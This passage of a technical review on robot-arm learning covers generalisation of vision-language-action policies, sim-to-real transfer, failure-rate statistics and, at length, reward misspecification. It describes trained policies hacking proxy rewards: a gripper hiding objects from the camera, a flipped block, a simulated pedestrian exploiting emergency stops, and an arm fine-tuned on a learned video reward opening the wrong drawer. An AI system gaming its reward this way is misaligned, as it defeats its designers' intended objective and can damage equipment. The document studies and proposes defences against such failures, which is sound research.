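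In *RLinf-VLA*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of tests, and reinforcement learning raised OpenVLA's average in unfamiliar conditions from 39.1% to 81.9%. They started from a weaker model than the supervised policies above, so the size of the gain is not comparable. In a small trial with a real arm closing a drawer, policies with and without the extra reinforcement learning each succeeded eight times out of ten.

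The direction of the result is therefore well supported in simulation, at least for one family of models and simple pick-and-place tasks. But even the better policy in the original study failed with more than a quarter of unseen objects. Also, none of these experiments counted hazards.

### Do larger and more varied training sets help?

More demonstrations with the same objects stop helping fairly early. Liu and colleagues tried up to 64,000 demonstrations, but success levelled off at about 16,000, in familiar conditions and with unseen objects and tables. Poyarkov and colleagues trained their supervised policy on only 2,000 and stopped training early, yet it beat the original. With objects anywhere on the table, Emukpere and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in SmolVLA between 10,000 and 100,000 demonstrations, and it succeeded in only 2% of attempts, though a larger model improved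 slightly.

These results give more reason to doubt the value of extra demonstrations than the value of varied objects, because the extra demonstrations included no new objects. A broader range of objects could still help with the visible route. VLAs start from models trained on huge numbers of web images, and Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on a few robot tasks erases some of what those models learned. They limited how far the weights of the early visual layers could move from their original values. On the real arm, average success on the changed tasks rose from 22.5% to 52.5%. Success on the familiar tasks rose about as much, from 40.0% to 72.5%, so their method improved the policy without narrowing the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

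For the hidden route, variety helps only if the policy has some input that reflects the hidden property, as with the fuel pellets that look alike. The right motion in the training data must also depend on that property. LIBERO fails this second condition because it gives every object the same density, so a carton's weight depends only on its size. Xu suspects human demonstrations have a similar flaw, because people may use one style of motion for many different objects.

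Vo and colleagues varied mass, balance and friction independently of appearance in their simulated training data, but all three models still succeeded in fewer than 3% of attempts overall. When they removed all the random variation, ForceVLA's success on the simplest group of throwing tasks rose from 3.3% to 35.3%. This change also removed differences in camera view and layout, and it made the test easier as well as the training, so the result does not show that variety is harmful. Zhang, Ye and colleagues have released more than 5,000 demonstrations with varied physics, each labelled with the true physical values, but they report no policy trained on them.

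Sound reasoning and indirect evidence support varying the physics in training, which is also the York team's first recommendation. A direct test would train two policies that differ only in whether the objects' weights varied during training, and would give both a force sensor. For a glovebox arm, the test would use pellets that look alike but differ in weight, and would count drops and collisions as well as finished jobs.

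## Rewards that ask for the wrong behaviour

Another of the York team's four causes of excess speed is a reward that gives too much weight to finishing quickly. Training with more varied pellets would not slow the arm down in this case. Researchers call the fault reward misspecification, a gap between the intended objective, which is what the designers want, and the proxy reward, which is the score that training raises.

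More training usually reduces a learning error, because a policy with a learning error still scores poorly on its own reward. A policy with a misspecified reward can score very well, and more training can make its behaviour worse. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turn this into a definition. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy reward $R$, and $J_{R^*}(\pi)$ its expected return under the intended reward $R^*$. An update from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ causes reward hacking if

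$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi)$$

The training log contains only the proxy reward, so it records such an update as progress.

A reward can be misspecified in three ways:

- **A missing term.** The reward leaves out something that matters. If it pays for each pellet in the tray and nothing else, the policy has no reason to avoid scraping the glovebox wall.
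- **A wrong weight.** The reward includes everything that matters but in the wrong proportions, such as a collision penalty that is small next to the bonus for speed.
- **A faulty measurement of success.** The reward pays for the right thing, but the software that checks for it makes mistakes, such as counting a pellet as gripped when the gripper only hides it from the camera.

### How a low penalty produces a fast arm

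Suppose an arm carries a part over a distance $d$ at speed $v$. The reward charges $c$ for every second. The arm collides with something with probability $kv^2$, and each collision costs a penalty $P$. The average cost of a trip is

$$C(v) = \frac{cd}{v} + Pkv^2$$

As the arm speeds up, the charge for time falls and the charge for collisions rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, at $-cd/v^2 + 2Pkv = 0$, so the best speed is

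$$v^* = \sqrt[3]{\frac{cd}{2Pk}}$$

With the illustrative values $d = 1$ metre, $c = 1$, $k = 0.05$ and $P = 10$, the best speed is 1 metre per second, and the arm collides on one trip in 20. Raising $P$ to 1000 lowers the best speed to about 0.22 metres per second and the collision rate to about one trip in 430.

Suppose a collision is as bad as 1,000 seconds of lost time, but the designers set the penalty at 10. A policy that speeds up from 0.22 to 1 metre per second cuts its average cost under the proxy reward from 4.66 to 1.50. With the correct penalty, the same change raises its average cost from 6.96 to 51. This is reward hacking by the definition above, although the policy exploits no bug and detects every object correctly.

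In the same formula, if the penalty $P$ is zero, a faster arm always scores higher, so the policy learns to move as fast as the software allows. The formula depends on $P$ and $k$ only through their product, so a simulator in which collisions are 100 times too rare produces the same excess speed as a penalty that is 100 times too low. Discounting makes slower completion score lower even if the designers set $c$ to zero.

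The cube root weakens the penalty's effect on speed, so raising the penalty a hundredfold slows the arm by a factor of less than five. To bring collisions down to one trip in 10,000, the designers would need a penalty of about 112,000, which they could not calculate without knowing $k$. Constrained training limits how often collisions may happen instead of penalising each one, so the designers don't have to search for a penalty.

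### Early cases

In two cases from 2017, controllers learned the wrong behaviour because the reward measured success badly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a robot to grasp an object, basing its reward on people's judgements of short video clips. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people watching. The researchers then added visual cues to make depth easier to judge. Opryshko and colleagues cite a second case, in which the reward for stacking blocks depended on the height of a block's bottom face. The policy learned to flip the block over, which raised that face without stacking anything.

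In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) found that their reward terms were badly balanced when they tested a simulated delivery robot on wheels. They trained a simulated pedestrian to make the robot hit it. The pedestrian earned between 100 and 200 for a collision, and up to 1 at every time step for being close to the moving robot. Often it caused no collision. Instead, it walked in front of the robot, triggered the emergency stop, stepped away so that the robot restarted, and repeated this until time ran out.

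The reward for being close was much smaller than the reward for a collision, but the pedestrian could collect it at every step. When Huck and colleagues rewarded only the riskiest moment of each run, they no longer saw this behaviour, and the tests took 19% to 61% less computing time. Small per-step penalties in a robot arm's reward add up in the same way, so designers need to compare the total of each term over a whole attempt.

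### An arm that learned to open the wrong drawer

A hand-written reward usually needs the exact positions of objects. A simulator can supply them, but a camera on a real robot does not measure them directly. Engineers therefore increasingly use a learned reward, a neural network that scores an attempt from video and the written instruction. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what a policy learns when it is trained to increase such a score.

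One experiment used a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into a short sequence of actions. The policy had already learned from demonstrations to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet, though not reliably. The cabinet's upper drawer was partly open. PPO then fine-tuned the policy over 5,040 attempts, using Robometer, a learned reward introduced in *Robometer* (2026). Robometer receives eight video frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and outputs the probability that the attempt succeeded.

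Luo and colleagues judged the attempts separately, using the simulator's record of the drawer positions. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer moved more than 20 millimetres further out. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. As a control, they fine-tuned the same policy with a reward based on how far the middle drawer had actually opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

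| Reward used for fine-tuning | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned reward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose in all five training runs with Robometer. The control runs used the same starting policy, cabinet and training algorithm, so the reward caused the difference. The problem also occurred with RoboReward-8B. Robometer's published recipe did not help. It adds a reward for progress and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of attempts at the same task, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of real successes.

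Robometer would have passed two checks that engineers commonly make before they trust a learned reward. The first is whether the reward separates successes from failures. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but 83% of the failures opened neither drawer far enough to count, and those are easy to score correctly. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The second check is whether the success rate rises during training, which it did.

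Luo and colleagues then rescored stored videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With an instruction to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than attempts that opened the top one (0.60). Robometer's score therefore depends on the type of task, but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names.

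Whether fine-tuning improved this policy depends on how serious a wrong-drawer failure is. If a success is worth 1 and a wrong-drawer failure is worth $-w$, fine-tuning changes the average value of 100 attempts by $10.2 - 10.9w$, which is negative when $w$ is above about 0.94. A wrong-drawer failure wastes a few seconds in a kitchen, but it is far more serious in a glovebox if the drawer holds loose radioactive material.

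The effect carried over to a real arm. Luo and colleagues built a full-scale physical copy of the cabinet and ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 with no further training, for 120 trials per reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% with the original policy to 24.2% after fine-tuning with Robometer and 10.0% after fine-tuning on the true opening. Successes rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the true opening. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two fine-tuning rewards has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is clearer than its size. All of these policies were far too unreliable to deploy.

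### Why the wrong drawer became more common

It may seem odd that wrong-drawer failures multiplied when Robometer scored them slightly lower than successes. The explanation that Luo and colleagues give starts from a standard model of fine-tuning, in which training raises the average reward but pays for moving away from the starting policy. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the probability that the starting policy produces an attempt $\tau$, the new policy $\pi$ maximises

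$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\, r(\tau) \;-\; \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another cannot raise the total. This means that $r(\tau) - \beta \log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))$ must have the same value for every attempt, which gives

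$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Fine-tuning thus multiplies the probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A lower $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

The table applies this rule to the drawer. The starting shares and the first two scores are rounded from the experiment, and the score for other failures follows from Robometer's overall average of 0.32. For simplicity, every attempt with the same outcome has the same score, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

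| Outcome | Share before | Score | $e^{\text{score}/0.5}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 48% |

For example, the new share of wrong-drawer failures is $0.14 \times 3.39$ divided by the sum of all three products, 2.07. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both grow because they replace attempts that score much lower. In general, when optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Wrong-drawer failures average 0.61, well above the overall average of 0.32.

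The measured shares after training were 27%, 25% and 48%. These are close to the predicted shares, but that is weak evidence for the rule because a different $\beta$ would have given different predictions. Luo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by setting $\beta$ to match the rise in Robometer's score during training. The rule then predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 percentage points, while the measured rise over eight training runs was 10.2 points. The rule underestimates the change partly because it only reweights attempts the starting policy already makes, whereas fine-tuning can also create new behaviour.

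Luo and colleagues found the same shift in another experiment, which started from a different policy and compared its attempts in identical scenes before and after fine-tuning with Robometer. Among attempts that had failed in other ways before fine-tuning, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

The rule also implies that the danger depends on the starting policy. Suppose a policy already succeeds in 90% of attempts and fails in each of the two ways in 5%. With the scores above, the average would be 0.616, just above the wrong drawer's 0.61, so weak optimisation would make wrong-drawer failures slightly rarer. The danger should be greatest when a policy mostly fails, which is also when engineers most want to fine-tune it.

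If a learned reward scores wrong-drawer failures above successes, strong optimisation eventually replaces even successes with those failures. This happened when Luo and colleagues restricted training to choosing among 24 fixed noise patterns for the diffusion policy. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 in 64 attempts and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. A falling success rate would alert the engineers, but milder optimisation is harder to catch because successes rise too.

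### Predicting the problem before training

Because the rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, engineers can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a second task, in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. With a decoy of nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube in the second position, whether that was the bright red cube or the decoy. The rule therefore predicted trouble when the decoy was in the second position, but not when the cubes swapped places.

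Both predictions were correct. Fine-tuning raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% when the decoy was in the second position, and lowered them from 18% to zero when the cubes were swapped. A third prediction, for training that mixed near-red and blue decoys, was also correct.

In the resulting check, engineers run the starting policy, label each attempt by its outcome, score every attempt with the learned reward, and compare the average score of wrong-object attempts with that of the attempts they could replace. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were correct for all nine sets of training runs, and Luo and colleagues made seven of them in advance. The check also flagged a problem when applied to video from the real arm, where the original policy's wrong-drawer failures had an average score of 0.59, compared with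 0.10 for all its trials.

However, somebody has to define the bad outcome before labelling it. The check would miss a policy that slams the correct drawer hard enough to break it, because that attempt counts as a success.

### Perceived success and true success

The drawer policy already had some skill when fine-tuning began. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) instead trained policies from random behaviour, with a learned reward as the only signal. Such a policy tries many more strange movements, so it has more chances to find one that the reward model scores wrongly. Their reward model, also called SOLE-R1, writes out its reasoning about what has changed in the video and then estimates progress towards the goal. They compared it with other models on 40 tasks, six of them on a real arm.

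For each task, Schroeder and colleagues compared the policy's true success with its perceived success, which is the highest progress the reward model reported. When true success is low but perceived success is high, the policy is reward hacking, meaning it has found movements that the model wrongly scores as progress. When both are low, the rewards are too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from, which they call a signal-limited failure.

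Policies trained with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, general-purpose models that newer versions have since replaced, failed mostly through reward hacking, while those trained with SOLE-R1 had mostly signal-limited failures. The SOLE-R1 policies succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5 and five for Gemini 3 Pro.

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. In 9% of SOLE-R1's failures, 42% of GPT-5's and 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's, the cause was that the reward model falsely detected success. One typical mistake was to classify an object hidden from view as lifted, much like the mistake people made in 2017. SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34%, was missing a brief event such as first contact or a button press.

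A signal-limited failure is easier to deal with than reward hacking because engineers can see from the low score that the policy does not work. A policy that hacks its reward scores highly, so they may put it on a real arm. Some of the signal-limited policies repeatedly tapped a handle or regrasped an object without making progress, which could still damage equipment on a real arm.

### Scoring errors on real robot videos

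In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately models score robots' attempts at tasks. They collected 2,831 examples from real robots, each pairing a video with an instruction, and a person confirmed every score on a scale from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (a perfect result). Of 22 models, their own RoboReward-8B had the lowest average error, 0.665 points. GPT-5 mini came next at 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, had an error of 0.906.

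Some individual errors were much larger than those averages. In one video, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer and the model gave it a 2. Training on these scores would reward the arm for failing and make it less likely to keep a correct movement.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned a policy on a real WidowX arm using different sources of reward and tested each result in 20 trials.

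| Source of reward | Toy moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate model produced the better policy on both tasks. In separate simulations, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's success was 0.83. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on stored videos is a useful guide to how well a reward will work in training.

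That conclusion is compatible with the drawer experiment, where RoboReward-8B also raised the success rate, but it applies to success, not safety. A reward model can have a low average error and still make the mistakes that training amplifies. For example, a model might score every attempt correctly, except that it gives each wrong-drawer failure 5 instead of 1. If 14% of attempts opened the wrong drawer, its average error would be $0.14 \times 4 = 0.56$, lower than that of any of the 22 models. RoboReward-8B came close to this pattern in the drawer experiment, where it gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

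### Repairs and their limits

Luo and colleagues propose a repair that changes the video the reward model receives. After each simulated attempt, their software returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, renders the frames again, and has Robometer score them. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looks like one that opened nothing, and its average score drops from 0.61 to 0.19.

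With this reward, successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as when the true drawer opening was used as the reward. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures were 10.8%, down from 24.2% with the ordinary Robometer reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong-cube stacks disappeared and successes rose from 19% to 82%. The problem returned when Luo and colleagues rendered the frames again without moving the objects back, so the improvement came from moving them back.

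This repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it cannot correct rewards during training on a real arm. If the arm knocks over a jar on its way to the drawer, the software stands the jar up again before Robometer scores the attempt. This removes the reward for moving the wrong object, but it also hides damage to that object, so designers would need a separate penalty for disturbing things. A crude penalty can reduce how often the arm completes its task. Luo and colleagues tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. The starting policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but 85 of those successes had moved another drawer that far. Because of this, training with the rule cut successes to 25 in 512 attempts.

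Another approach is to train the reward model on more failures. Most robot videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues made failures out of them by pairing a video with an instruction it does not fulfil, or by cutting the video short. Without these examples, their smaller model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. When Schroeder and colleagues removed realistic failed attempts from SOLE-R1's training data, policies earned high scores for hovering near an object or lining up with it. But RoboReward-8B still rewarded the wrong drawer, even though its training included videos with mismatched instructions. Luo and colleagues recommend examples in which the robot performs the requested action on a different object in the same scene, though they did not train a reward model that way.

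Multiplying Robometer's score by the estimate of a small classifier, trained on outcomes labelled by the simulator, raised successes by 15.5 points from the second starting policy and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. The classifier alone did just as well. However, it needed 384 labelled attempts and works for only one task, whereas a learned reward is appealing because it should work for many tasks without new labels.

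Other repairs address problems with rewards computed from camera images. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) filters out visual changes unrelated to the task, so that they affect the reward less. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) attaches a confidence estimate to each predicted reward, because predictions get worse when something blocks the view. Neither method can recover information missing from the image, such as how hard the gripper squeezes. *TaRL* (2026) therefore learns part of the reward from touch sensors, which raised final success by up to 22% in simulation and 60% on real robots. Touch data could add a missing grip-force term to the reward, but only if the demonstrations show a safe grip.

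Opryshko and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and screen the experience that the policy learns from. For each surprising reward, their software trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with the new experience and one without it. It estimates both copies' future return and discards the experience if including it lowers the estimate. In one test, a simple simulated arm had to reach a target, but a hidden button gave a bonus of 50 if the arm stayed in one small area for 15 frames. Under ordinary training, the arm learned to exploit the bonus. With screening, it performed about as well as an arm trained on the true reward.

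If the estimate is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the method is guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. But an accurate estimate requires an initial set of experience without any reward hacking. Random movements were enough for the hidden button because they rarely trigger it. The drawer policy opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts before fine-tuning began, so someone would first have to find and remove those attempts.

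Screening would also fail in the speed example. The penalty is too low in every trip, including those in the initial set, so the software would learn to estimate returns with the same wrong penalty and would accept experience that makes the arm faster. Better video scoring would not help either, because the reward already detects every collision correctly but penalises it too little. Somebody has to decide how many seconds of work a collision is worth, or set a limit that does not depend on the reward. Schroeder and colleagues likewise state that SOLE-R1 does not replace a robot's safety mechanisms, and that physical robots also need external constraints and monitoring.

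## How far training results carry over to the real arm

A policy trained with a correct reward can score highly in the simulator and still fail often on the real arm. To find out why, engineers need to distinguish the learning error, the generalisation error, and the extra failures that appear when the kind of situation changes, such as from simulator to real hardware.

### Three parts of the failure rate

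Here, a "kind of situation" means a probability distribution over tasks. In *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020) treat each door that a robot might open as a separate task, and the whole job as a distribution over doors. For a glovebox arm, the distribution would give the probability of each combination of object, weight, position and lighting.

Let $F_{\text{train}}$ be the failure rate in the training situations, $F_{\text{new}}$ the expected failure rate in fresh situations from the same distribution, and $F_{\text{real}}$ the failure rate in deployment. Then

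$$F_{\text{real}} = \underbrace{F_{\text{train}}}_{\text{learning error}} + \underbrace{(F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{train}})}_{\text{generalisation error}} + \underbrace{(F_{\text{real}} - F_{\text{new}})}_{\text{shift loss}}$$

This always holds, because the added terms cancel. A policy that fails in 2% of its training situations, 5% of fresh simulated ones and 20% of real ones has a learning error of 2 points, a generalisation error of 3 and a shift loss of 15. The last two can be negative, for instance if the real work is easier than the training.

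The "wrong velocities" in the York team's table are a learning error, so engineers can find the fault by replaying the training situations in the simulator. They have to judge failures by the intended objective, because a misspecified reward can hide them.

Each remedy works mainly on one part:

| Part | Longer training | More situations from the same simulator | A more accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
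| Learning error | Usually reduces it | Little effect, or a small rise | Little effect |
| Generalisation error | Can increase it | Reduces it | Little effect |
| Shift loss | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | Reduces it |

Another option is to train on the real arm, which changes the training distribution itself. Imrie and colleagues say this may be needed when the simulator is not close enough to reality.

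The sum does not show where a shift loss comes from. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, sort the causes with a classical bound for yes-or-no predictions:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(\mathcal{D}_S, \mathcal{D}_T) + \lambda^*$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of a predictor $h$ in the source (the simulator) and the target (the real arm). The divergence $d$ measures how much the input distributions of the two differ, and $\lambda^*$ is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single predictor can reach.

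Suppose a predictor has to judge from an image whether 0.8 radians per second is a safe speed. That speed is always safe in the simulator, where every pellet is light plastic, and never safe on the real arm, where the pellets look identical but are heavy. The images already match, so $d$ is zero and making them more realistic cannot help. But every predictor misjudges each image either in the simulator or on the real arm, so $\lambda^*$ is 1 and the bound puts no useful limit on the error on the real arm.

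He and Xu use the bound only as an analogy for robot control. The bound assumes separate predictions, but an arm's mistakes change what its camera shows next.

### Where the simulator and the arm differ

Friction is one source of shift loss. Two fingers that each press with force $N$ can support a load of $2\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. Suppose each finger presses on a 0.3 kg object with 8 newtons. With a $\mu$ of 0.5, which the simulator might use, the grip holds at upward accelerations up to 16.9 m/s². If the real value is 0.3, the limit is only 6.2 m/s². A policy that learned to lift at 10 m/s² would therefore drop the object every time on the real arm, despite never dropping it in simulation.

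Contact is harder to model. Kroemer and colleagues explain that motion is smooth while the same surfaces stay in contact but changes abruptly when a contact forms or breaks, so a small difference in position can have a large effect. A peg that slides into its hole in simulation may jam on a real edge. According to He and Xu, contact forces also depend on fine surface details that the standard robot description format does not record. They expect randomised training to work less well for touch than for vision, but nobody has run a controlled comparison.

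Delay matters more the faster the arm moves. If the hand moves at half a metre per second and the real system takes 40 milliseconds longer to respond than the simulated one, the hand travels another two centimetres before a new command takes effect. Real cameras also add noise, blur and small position errors, and depth cameras can return wrong distances or none at all.

Engineers can reduce some of these differences by measuring the real system. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot whose policy carried over only after researchers improved the simulator's model of the motors. A scene's appearance is easier to copy. In one system, policies trained on images rendered from reconstructions of real scenes averaged 86.25% success on real robots, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

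### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation, which Azimi and colleagues used for their block-lifting arm, deals with whatever differences remain. The software draws the simulator's settings $\xi$ at random from a chosen range, and training looks for the policy with the best average return across them:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

Researchers hope that the real arm falls within the range, so that the policy handles it as one more variation. According to He and Xu, researchers first used the method in 2017 to locate real objects with a detector trained only on synthetic images, and in 2018 extended it to mass, friction, damping and delay.

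Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, tested how well simulation training carries over to a real two-armed robot in more than 10,000 trials on that robot. They trained versions of OpenVLA-OFT entirely in simulation, first on 100 demonstrations per task and then by reinforcement learning, with or without randomising the background, lighting, clutter, camera position and table height. The simulated tests also included conditions absent from the training data.

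| Task | Demonstrations only: simulated / real | With reinforcement learning: simulated / real | With reinforcement learning and randomisation: simulated / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a bell | 11% / 0% | 42% / 36.9% | 60% / 50.8% |
| Place an empty cup | 23% / 6.8% | 65% / 34.8% | 87% / 51.4% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 15% / 0% | 52% / 9.6% | 72% / 16.2% |
| Stack two bowls | 33% / 21.2% | 60% / 59.2% | 68% / 64.6% |
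| Pick up two bottles | 10% / 0% | 48% / 26.5% | 67% / 30.8% |
| Average | 18.4% / 5.6% | 53.4% / 33.4% | 70.8% / 42.8% |

Both steps improved real success on every task. But the average gap between simulated and real success also grew, from 12.8 points to 20.0 and then 28.0, so simulated success predicted real success less accurately as the policy improved. The final policy's gap was 3.4 points on the bowls but 55.8 on the hammer. Jin and colleagues do not explain the hammer result. One possible reason is that none of the five settings changes mass or friction, and swinging a held tool depends on both.

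In separate tests without reinforcement learning, table height was the most useful single setting, raising average real success from 7.2% to 26.6%. Camera position came next at 20.8%, and lighting alone reached 12.9%. All five settings together reached 37.8%, compared with 42.8% for the policy that also had reinforcement learning, though the two policies output their actions differently. Jin and colleagues also set gravity, friction and bounciness to unrealistic values, which reduced real success less than crude rendering did. They measured only success, so this result does not show how physics errors affect drops or collisions.

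Widening the training range does not always help. In *AffordSim* (2026), the VLA π0.5 learned from simulated demonstrations to put a banana on a plate, and its success rate on the real arm rose from 10% to 50% as the range of training positions grew to 20 centimetres. At 30 centimetres it was 40%, but each figure comes from ten trials, so the drop is one additional failure. The number of demonstrations also grew with the range. He and Xu note that engineers still choose these ranges mostly by trial and error, and that a policy trained over too wide a range can become needlessly cautious.

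How simulated training data compares with real data depends on what the real data covers. *Zero-HLM* (2026) tested humanoid robots on real tasks in conditions that the real demonstrations did not cover. A robot trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 69% of attempts, while one trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 23%. The simulated set was both larger and more varied, so variety may explain only part of the difference.

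### New scenes and new tasks

In the π_RL study, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune π0.5 in simulation on 4,352 combinations of object, receptacle and table, then tested it with changed textures, unseen objects, altered instructions and different starting positions.

Before reinforcement learning, the policy failed in 59.9% of attempts on the training combinations and 73.6% in the changed conditions. Afterwards it failed in 9.1% and 50.7%. The failure rate fell by about 51 points on the training combinations but only 23 in the changed conditions, so anyone who judged progress by the training score would have expected more than twice the actual improvement. The gap between the two failure rates grew from 13.7 points to 41.6, but this does not necessarily mean that reinforcement learning made the policy more fragile, because a policy that fails most of the time in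 familiar conditions has little success left to lose in unfamiliar ones.

Chen and colleagues call the relative gains comparable, at 126.7% in familiar conditions and 102.3% in changed ones, but those figures come from different variants of their method. The variant that gained 126.7% in familiar conditions gained 86.7% in changed ones.

Gains also carried over to a new scene in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot follows five instructions in a row. Reinforcement learning in three scenes raised success in a fourth from 61.3% to 79.1%. Training in the fourth scene gave 87.0%, so most of the gain did not require training there.

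In the MetaWorld benchmark, the policies were trained on 45 tasks and then tested on five others. Success on the training tasks kept rising, but success on the new ones fluctuated without clearly improving. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning refines how a policy moves more than it expands what the policy can do. Training a glovebox arm to move pellets may help it move them under a different lamp, but it is no evidence that the arm can pull a cable free.

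A policy trained in a simulator that closely copied the scene's appearance succeeded in 40% of attempts at a pick-and-place task on a real Franka arm. A policy trained only on demonstrations never completed the task.

### What a run of clean trials shows

The most direct way to bound the failure rate is to test the finished policy on the real arm. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

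$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. With 300 clean trials the bound is about 1%, and one failure among them would raise it to about 1.6%. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 clean trials. At 30 seconds each, that is more than ten days of continuous testing.

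Few robot studies run enough trials to establish a low failure rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) write in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most report 20 to 40 trials. Even with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 14% for 20 trials and 7% for 40. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers and found that only 15 both isolated the claimed effect and reported how much the results varied. They found no independent replication that met their definition.

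The formula also applies only when the trials are independent samples of glovebox work, and 300 lifts of one pellet from one spot are not. The policy has to stay fixed, so engineers must restart the count after retraining. If they test several policies and keep the one with the cleanest record, that record will overstate the policy's reliability.

### A guarantee from the training situations

A guarantee based on trial counts requires fresh situations that played no part in training. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") can instead give a guarantee from the same situations that engineers use to tune the policy, but the guarantee gets weaker the more the tuning changes the policy. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) brought the theory to robot control in *PAC-Bayes Control* by treating each environment as one training example. They applied it to a drone avoiding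 obstacles and a simulated arm grasping objects.

Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to policies that start from demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training environments,

$$C_{\mathcal{D}}(P) \le C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\!\left(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\right)}{2N}}$$

The terms are as follows:

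- $P$ is a probability distribution over policies. The robot draws a policy from it before each attempt, and the guarantee covers the average over these draws.
- $C_{\mathcal{D}}(P)$ is the expected cost in new environments from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If a failure costs 1 and a success costs 0, it is the failure rate $F_{\text{new}}$.
- $C_S(P)$ is the average cost in the $N$ training environments, which is the learning error.
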